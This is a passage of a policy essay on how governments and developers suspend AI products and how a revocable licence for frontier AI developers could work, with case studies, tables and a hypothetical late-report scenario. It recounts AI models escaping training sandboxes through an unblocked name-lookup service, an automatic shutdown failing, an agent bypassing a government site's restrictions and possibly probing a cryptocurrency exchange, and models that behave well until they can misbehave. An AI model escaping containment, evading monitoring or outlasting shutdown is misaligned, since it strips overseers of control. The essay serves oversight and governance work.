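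A month later, on 20 September, another model got outside its training environment. OpenAI was training it to identify the author of a blog post without access to the live internet. The model found that it could still reach the service that turns domain names into network addresses, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the model tested the route by asking for the capital of France. The model then sent 18 more questions, four of them about searching the web, fetching websites or finding another way out.

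OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That was well beyond the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for its most urgent alerts.

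The escape did little damage, but OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company paused training, evaluation and most use of tools for its most capable models. Under conditions it set itself, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming (deliberately attacking its own systems to find weak points) before resuming. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so customers didn't lose service straight away.

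OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that all reinforcement learning for the company's frontier models now uses a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI had also told its agents to try to break out of their environments, reach forbidden services and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. The agents found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about, and it says it fixed them. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one.

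It isn't clear whether anyone outside OpenAI checked any of this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. OpenAI published it on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, too late for an outside expert to object to the plan. No US law required an outsider to approve the restart.

A voluntary pause has some advantages. OpenAI didn't have to wait for a regulator to gather evidence, and its tests went well beyond the gap that had caused the trouble. Few outside inspectors could have attacked the system so thoroughly in 11 days. But the company was judging its own repairs while its largest training runs were paused. Gina Neff, who runs a technology policy centre at Cambridge, had called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. OpenAI also doesn't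 always report problems promptly. According to TechSpot, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

OpenAI has since moved towards a more formal approach. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outside inspector could test this by giving the order and timing how long the output takes to stop.

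### Blocks in Italy, South Korea and Southeast Asia

Privacy regulators and communications ministries have stopped AI products too. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority, which held no hearing before issuing the order, also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the authority published a list of conditions with deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and a question about users' ages. The authority let OpenAI introduce a proper age-checking system later.

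Italy's block on ChatGPT disrupted people's work, but perhaps only briefly. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery. The investigation continued long after the block was lifted. In December 2024 the data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

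South Korea used a gentler method with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its privacy commission sent questions at the end of January 2025, and DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On the commission's advice, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February. Existing users could keep using it. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent personal data, including users' prompts, abroad without consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts to a Chinese company, revised its privacy policy, and restored downloads on 28 April. During the suspension, anyone in Korea could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main models and run them privately. This mattered little because the commission was concerned about where the app sent data, but it would have mattered a great deal if the models themselves had been dangerous.

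In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent two notices, and thought the replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse. It blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January, after the social network X, which hosts Grok, had added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on condition that X kept to written commitments, and said it would block Grok again if the violations resumed. Indonesia's arrangement is close to a stayed suspension, and no other authority in these cases said as clearly what would happen after a breach.

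### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court against the US government when the June order arrived. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The court case tests whether judges will protect a developer from a government that may be punishing it, although the designation does not take away permission to operate.

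The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and different courts heard the challenges. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

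The government's argument has some merit, since an army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change how a tool behaves in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could have bought a different product, and that branding the company a risk went further than that worry required. Anthropic's argument looks stronger, at least about motive.

The appeals ruling is also hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to cut off users and shut down their own systems. A developer with that ability has some control over a customer's model. If Congress wants developers to have such controls, it will need to say when a government customer may count them against a developer.

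Court review was slow compared with the suspensions. Anthropic sued in March and waited more than six months for the appeals ruling. At that pace, a ruling on the June order would have come around the end of December. Judges can act faster in an emergency. Within three weeks of the lawsuit, the California court temporarily blocked the designation before it, but even that took about as long as Fable 5 was offline.

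The dispute left people suspicious of the June order. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. The evidence is mixed. The government gave no written details, and Anthropic found that rival models could do the same things. But the complaint came from Amazon, officials soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, and they lifted the order within three weeks. A grudge may have made officials quicker to act without being their main reason. A published standard would have protected Anthropic from an order made in bad faith and spared honest officials this suspicion.

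### What so few cases can show

| Product | Who stopped it | Chance to respond first | Time off | What the company did to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless cars | California DMV | None, then five days to appeal | Never regained its driverless permits | Changed its software and leaders, resumed with human drivers |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | None | 19 days | Blocked the bypass, promised early government access |
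| OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | No outside order | 11 days | Closed the gap, attacked its own systems |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | None | 4 weeks | Added privacy notices, a right to object and an age question |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea | DeepSeek, on official advice | Two weeks of questions | 10 weeks | Revised its privacy policy, stopped a data transfer |
| Grok in Malaysia | Communications regulator | Two notices | 12 days | Added safeguards |

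Regulators often hesitate to use their strongest sanctions against large companies, but the US government cut off a model with a great many users. Even so, all the companies in the table kept part of their business. Anthropic's customers still had its older models, Koreans who already had DeepSeek's app could keep using it, and Cruise could test with a safety driver. We can't tell from these cases whether a government would suspend everything a frontier developer sells.

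Cruise was suspended the longest, perhaps partly because few people depended on it. But one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a road, and regulators believed the company had hidden this, so they might have been just as strict with a company that was harder to replace.

The conditions for restoring a product mostly addressed the fault that had led to its suspension, which made them easy to check but narrow. Anthropic's new classifier addressed people who trick Fable 5 into helping them, but it could not stop a model from misbehaving by itself during testing. Qianlong reported that in July and August Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems because a partner had misconfigured the test network. Mythos 5 was one of the models involved.

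The 2026 cases are all less than a year old, so it is too soon to say whether the repairs will last. OpenAI's second containment failure came within weeks of its first pause. The August repairs may have been inadequate, or better monitoring may have caught an escape that OpenAI would previously have missed. Since the alert worked but the shutdown failed, both could be true.

The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Formal orders make the news, but a developer that quietly delays a model after an official calls may never appear in a list like this one. The public learned from a report in The Information that the government had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If such requests are common, informal pressure may already restrain developers more than formal suspensions do, with no record of what officials asked for or whether they were right.

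## How a revocable permission for frontier developers could work, and where it could fail

A licence would at least require officials to put such requests in writing, stating what a developer must stop, why, and what it must show before it can start again. Officials would also need a less drastic option than closing the company, because a threat to cut off all its customers is hard to believe.

In one workable design, a licensing body would issue each company a licence made up of four permissions: training models, using them internally, releasing them to the public, and adding computing capacity. It could then withdraw one permission and leave the others in place.

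### Splitting the licence

Parts of this design already have advocates. Smith proposed separate licences for computing hardware, training and deployment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring government approval for training a model, publishing its weights, and offering access through a programming interface. They point to nuclear power, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. OpenAI similarly has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

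Internal use should require a separate permission because some failures appear only when staff start relying on a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, after which it paused access. A licensing body that controlled only public releases would have had no authority over that model.

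The idea for the capacity permission comes from the Federal Reserve's asset cap on Wells Fargo. A developer that lost this permission could keep using its existing chips but couldn't add more for frontier training.

The company would hold the licence because rules that apply only to models above a certain size can miss capable small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the size threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Each sanction would still apply to a specific activity, so suspending a company's training would not have to shut down its chatbot.

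Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A sensible rule might be that a developer has no right to release a new model until the licensing body approves it, after which the body needs evidence to withdraw its approval. Released models should have the stronger protection because customers build their work around them.

### Terms for each permission

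The triggers, time limits and return tests in this table are inferences from the medical and corporate cases. None of the authors above proposes them in this form.

| Permission | What triggers a stop | Who can order it | Time limit before a tribunal must decide | Conditions on probation | Evidence needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model gets past its containment, or a required monitor or shutdown fails | Duty officer | 21 days | Outside tests of containment, unannounced shutdown drills | Outside testers confirm the repair and find no other way out |
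| Internal use | A model evades monitoring or works against staff instructions, or someone steals its weights | Duty officer | 14 days | Fewer users and tasks, logs copied to a monitor | A new test catches the failure, followed by a trial with a few users |
| Public release | A model adds seriously to existing dangers, and a narrower limit wouldn't control it | Head of the licensing body | 7 days | Vetted customers only, fast reporting of bypasses | Outside testers can't repeat the misuse or close variations on it |
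| New capacity | Repeated failures, a broken condition or a false report | Tribunal, after a hearing | No interim stop | A cap on computing for frontier training, regular counts of chips | Six months of inspections without a breach |

The time limits on interim stops are shorter where a stop would harm more people outside the developer. A stop on training can last three weeks because it mostly harms the developer, while a stop on a public model can last only one week because it also harms customers. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same 45 days for every kind of stop. New computing capacity needs no interim stop, since a developer can't install a data centre quickly.

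A week is too short to settle whether a complicated model is dangerous, but the tribunal would only have to decide whether there was good reason to continue the stop. UK interim orders tribunals similarly assess the risk a doctor poses without deciding the facts. If the tribunal continued the stop, it could review that decision every 30 days.

The licensing body should use the narrowest order that works. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) describes emergency orders that could apply only to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. A licensing body could likewise stop a model from running code on the internet while still letting people chat with it.

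Investigators should not sit on tribunals that hear cases they investigated. The UK adopted this separation for doctors. The tribunal could have a lawyer in the chair, a technical expert and a layperson. The expert would be hard to find because, as Smith notes, much of the expertise is in industry. A ban on anyone who holds shares in a developer or has worked for one in the past two years would exclude many of the best candidates, but a tribunal that included a rival's former manager would have little credibility.

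All this would cost money. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year. The larger sum would be 0.2% of revenue for a single developer earning $50 billion. A levy on developers could cover it without letting any of them choose its own inspector.

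### What carries over from medicine and law

The interim stop with a quick review carries over well to frontier developers, and so do conditions that an outsider can check, such as OpenAI's deadline for dealing with urgent alerts. The company also wants its monitoring tools to issue each alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An inspector could use the time stamps to check whether OpenAI met both limits.

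A licence would also stop a developer from relaxing a rule about when to pause development on its own. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company may have had good reasons, but under a licence it would have had to explain them to a regulator that could refuse the change.

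The rule that whoever seeks reinstatement bears the burden of proof applies only partly to AI developers. If the licensing body stops a model as a precaution, without finding that anyone broke a rule, it should have to keep showing that the danger remains, as the FRONTIER Act would require. If a tribunal has found a serious violation, the developer should have to show that it has fixed the cause, because it holds the records.

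Judging a company's remorse would work badly because the company can hire someone to write its apology. Excluding it for years would also work badly because it might go out of business before it could return, and so would using its peers as judges, because they are its competitors.

The licensing body should still be able to revoke a permission permanently if a developer lied repeatedly. It could revoke the training permission while another operator kept the existing products running.

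### What a developer would have to prove

Running a repaired system many times before reinstatement is a good test for common failures, but not for rare ones. If a model escapes with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no escapes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 300 runs without an escape, we can be fairly confident only that the escape rate is below 1%.

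In a review of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic found three that had reached real outside systems. Showing that a new setup had a lower rate would take about as many runs with no such incident, and even these would be reassuring only if they resembled the model's real work.

Outside testers therefore have to look for weaknesses, and the developer has to explain why its barriers should hold in situations nobody has tested. The developer can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

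A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, as OpenAI's argument for its September training run turned out to be. A licensing body should ask the developer to list the assumptions its argument depends on, and have the outside testers try to disprove those first. It should also require the developer to show that if one barrier failed, the others would hold.

Reinstatement can be gradual. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused certain runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed its workloads one at a time. A licensing body could also review workloads individually and restore the least dangerous first, which would reduce the pressure on it to approve everything at once.

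### A late report

Suppose a developer is training a model to search documents. The developer's own rules forbid the model from accessing the live internet, and its licence requires it to report a breach within 24 hours. The model gets onto the internet anyway, and the developer reports it late. The escape resembles OpenAI's in September, but the late report and everything after it are invented.

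- Hour 0: The model finds a network service that nobody blocked and uses it to send questions to an outside chatbot.
- Minute 20: Monitoring raises an alert.
- Minute 50: Staff can't show that the alert is false, so they order a shutdown. It fails on one group of machines.
- Hour 3: An engineer stops those machines by hand.
- Hour 24: The report is due. The engineers have drafted one, but the company's lawyers want a full account before they send anything.
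- Hour 60: The chatbot's operator notices the strange traffic and tells the licensing body.
- Hour 62: A duty officer asks the developer to explain and orders it to keep all its logs.
- Hour 66: The developer files its report, 42 hours late.
- Hour 70: The officer stops this training run and every other run behind the same barriers.

An outsider could plausibly notice a problem first. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

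The officer has good reason to act even though the model's questions were harmless, because the shutdown failed and nobody can rely on the developer to stop the next escape quickly. The late report alone would not justify stopping the training, but it makes the officer less willing to accept the developer's word that nothing else happened. The company's public products and other training continue.

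Inspectors arrive on the fourth day. They copy the logs and check whether the model sent its own weights anywhere or left programs running on outside machines. They also ask rival developers to check their own systems for the same gap.

The tribunal hears the case on day 10. The developer argues that it found and stopped the escape itself, and that it needed time to write an accurate report. The second point is weak, because the first report could have said only that a model had escaped and that details would follow. Emails show that the engineers wanted to send such a report. The tribunal decides on day 14 that the developer was careless about containment and shouldn't have waited to report, but that it didn't try to deceive anyone.

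The tribunal lets each training run resume once outside testers approve it. It imposes a year of conditions, including surprise shutdown drills, and requires the company to name an engineer who can send a first report without the lawyers' permission. It also orders a 30-day suspension of frontier training that takes effect only if another report is late.

In the second month, inspectors order a shutdown without warning, and one cluster takes four minutes to stop. The developer fixes the problem within a week. In the fifth month, another model finds a smaller gap. This time the run stops in under a minute, and the developer reports the incident within six hours. The licensing body pauses the affected run but does not activate the stayed suspension, because the developer did what the order required and activating it would encourage developers to hide future escapes.

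The conditions end after a year, but surprise drills continue for two more years. American nursing homes often got worse again after passing the inspections that released them from special supervision, and a developer could too.

If the logs instead showed that a manager had deleted records, the tribunal could cap the company's computing capacity and suspend frontier training until a monitor had direct access to the systems. It could also bar the manager from a safety post at any licensed developer, so that the manager couldn't take the same job at a rival.

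The FRONTIER Act would handle the original case less well. Developers would have to report a loss of control as a critical safety incident, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a model that asked a chatbot some questions probably wouldn't meet the bill's test of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could fine the developer about $2 million for the delay but would have no clear power to stop the training.

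### Checking that the developer has stopped

To check whether a developer has withdrawn a public model, a licensing body can simply try to use it from ordinary accounts. It would also have to look for access through the developer's partners and compare new models with the suspended one to catch near-copies.

Outsiders can't see training, so it is harder for them to confirm that it has stopped. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central shutdown system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and stops the models if the system itself fails. An inspector could have a live view of such a system, and perhaps a way to trigger the shutdown. However, the developer built the system, and an inspector who sees only its list of jobs can't spot a cluster that was never on the list.

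Inspectors would need an independent count of the developer's chips, which they could compare with purchase records and electricity use. Busy chips use much more power than idle ones, so inspectors could tell from a meter whether a whole data centre had stopped, but not whether the developer had stopped one model and kept training another on the same machines.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would later have to account for those records by showing what it had trained. The scheme needs secure chips, and it misses any chips that inspectors don't know about.

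A developer's own staff may be the best check now available on whether it has stopped training. Secretly continuing a large training run would require many engineers to cooperate, and any of them could tell the licensing body. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel open to developers and the public. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer who used the channel could lose their job. Restoring those protections would cost little and might do more to enforce a stop than new hardware.

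### Copies, people and computers that move

Revoking a developer's permission may not stop others from using its models, a problem that doesn't arise when a doctor loses a licence. A model's weights are a file, and cloud companies, partners or thieves may still have copies after the revocation.

The law can reach some of these copies. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and helped to get round it. A licence could also require developers to keep a register of all copies and encrypt them, so that a partner's copy would become useless once the developer withdrew the key. None of this would help much with a stolen copy. The best protection against theft is to make good security a condition of training, so that it is in place before the model is worth stealing.

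A licensing body can't meaningfully revoke permission to publish a model's weights once they are public. It would have to treat publication as a separate, one-time decision and test the model on the assumption that someone would remove its safeguards. Ball notes that people who have the weights can do this, often with little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he said this could change.

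If a developer lost its training permission, its researchers might join a competitor within weeks. That could be fine, because the competitor may be safer and researchers who had done nothing wrong would keep their careers. But managers who moved could recreate the conditions that led to the revocation, so the licensing body should keep records on senior individuals as well as companies.

A more serious difficulty is that developers could move abroad. Data centres are hard to move, but a developer could rent computing power in a country without a licensing system. The first country could ban sales of the resulting model to its residents, which would matter a good deal if that country was a large market. But it couldn't stop the model from escaping or helping someone build a weapon. A national licence needs agreements with the few other countries that have enough computing power for frontier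 training, because without those agreements it mainly protects against developers who want to stay.

### Rivals and customers

Stopping one developer helps its rivals. This is partly why the threat works, but it could also reward a rival that has the same fault and hasn't been caught. In the late-report case, the licensing body asked every developer to look for the same gap, and any rival that had it would have to stop the affected runs too. Applying the stop to every developer with the fault would be fairer and safer.

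Common rules would also help with costs. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that pays for this alone is at a disadvantage, which may help explain why voluntary restraint has been limited. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

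OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to change incentives, help with monitoring and coordination, and encourage international collaboration, so that safety keeps up with capabilities. The request can be right even though a company that has already paid for its own monitoring naturally wants its rivals to pay too. However, granting it would leave unlicensed foreign rivals with a cost advantage.

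The split licence deals fairly well with customers' dependence on a product, because the licensing body could revoke three of the four permissions without cutting off anyone outside the company. For the fourth, public release, it could require each developer to keep an older approved model ready to take over, as Anthropic was able to do in June. Hospitals or banks that couldn't tolerate a weaker model would need a second supplier, and the licensing body could warn them of this when it approved the first.

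A government's dependence on a model is harder to deal with. The defence ministry might insist on an exemption, perhaps with good reason. The law could require any exemption to be in writing and to expire unless a tribunal renewed it. In a war, though, the government would probably protect a supplier it needed, and developers would know this in advance. They could make themselves useful to the military to lower the chance that the licensing body acts, which is *q* in the deterrence inequality.

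### Too few developers to learn from

Medical boards still can't say which sanctions work, even though they can study thousands of disciplined doctors. A body that licensed frontier AI developers would have far fewer cases to study. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. If there were eight, and each had a one in four chance of a serious failure each year, the licensing body would see about ten failures in five years. That would be too few to work out which of a dozen license conditions helped prevent further failures.

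The licensing body could learn faster by studying training runs instead of companies. Developers carry out huge numbers of runs, which produce false alarms, blocked escape attempts and slow shutdowns long before a disaster. The body could require one kind of monitoring on a random half of comparable low-risk runs and another kind on the rest, then compare how quickly each detected a planted problem.

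This approach assumes that small failures have similar causes to large ones. That seems reasonable for a failed shutdown, but it may be wrong for a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. No amount of data on ordinary runs would rule out that risk, so the licensing body would still have to make some judgements in advance and accept that they might be wrong.

### Reasons to keep quiet

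A developer that fears suspension may test less and report less. A licensing body that relies heavily on developers' reports could then know less than it would without the power to suspend.

Aviation has a good way to encourage licence holders to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA rather than to the FAA, which licenses them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't suspend the pilot's licence for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

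A licensing body for AI could promise something similar. It would not suspend a developer as a penalty for an unintended failure reported on time, although it could still stop the run while the danger lasted. A developer that hid the failure would face the full range of sanctions. The difference has to be large, because a company may think it has a good chance of never getting caught.

In September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six new incidents while introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kahn reports that it has acknowledged dozens since the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have been as open if it had had a licence to lose.

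A better protection would be to send monitoring alerts to the developer and the licensing body at the same time, so that the developer could not choose to delay a report. Developers would object that most alerts are false and that the logs contain trade secrets. Sending only the most urgent alerts, with only the time and the affected system, would largely address these objections.

### Officials and incumbents

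A government that has the power to stop a developer can also use it to punish one. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government might start by asking whether a model has safeguards against helping to build cyberweapons and end up asking why the model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where registration gradually turned into licensing. He would keep testing voluntary.

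The danger is real, but voluntary testing hasn't avoided it. Loesel was writing in May, a month before the government used export controls against Anthropic. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment, which looks political whether or not it was. He wants a mandatory system whose decisions are time-limited, reversible and as public as possible. If officials are going to stop models anyway, they should at least have to follow rules that courts can enforce.

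The law should list the dangers that justify a stop, and a model's opinions should not be among them. The FRONTIER Act has other useful protections. The Commerce Secretary would have to send every emergency order to Congress within three days, publish each final order and explain any redactions. The Secretary couldn't replace an expired provisional order with another based on the same facts. A court reviewing a final order would have to set a timetable within ten days.

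Provisional orders remain the weak point because courts could barely review them and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish them. A licensing system should require the regulator to publish these orders too, within a few days, and let a judge suspend any that have no evidence behind them. Even then, a developer with large government contracts might give in to a private threat rather than go to court.

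Established companies might also use a licensing system against newcomers. Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. The usual response is to give larger developers more duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. Developers below its top tier would need certification only that they followed their own safety framework, not that the framework was good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

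A developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so a small company could soon train a model that only the largest companies can train today. It would make sense to reduce paperwork for small developers but apply the same containment rules to all developers whose models have the same dangerous abilities. The levy could pay for outside tests of small developers' models.

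The capacity permission would be the easiest for incumbents to abuse. They already have their chips, but a newcomer can't compete without buying more, and a few months' delay might put it out of business. A developer with no violations should therefore get permission for new capacity automatically unless the licensing body objects within 30 days.
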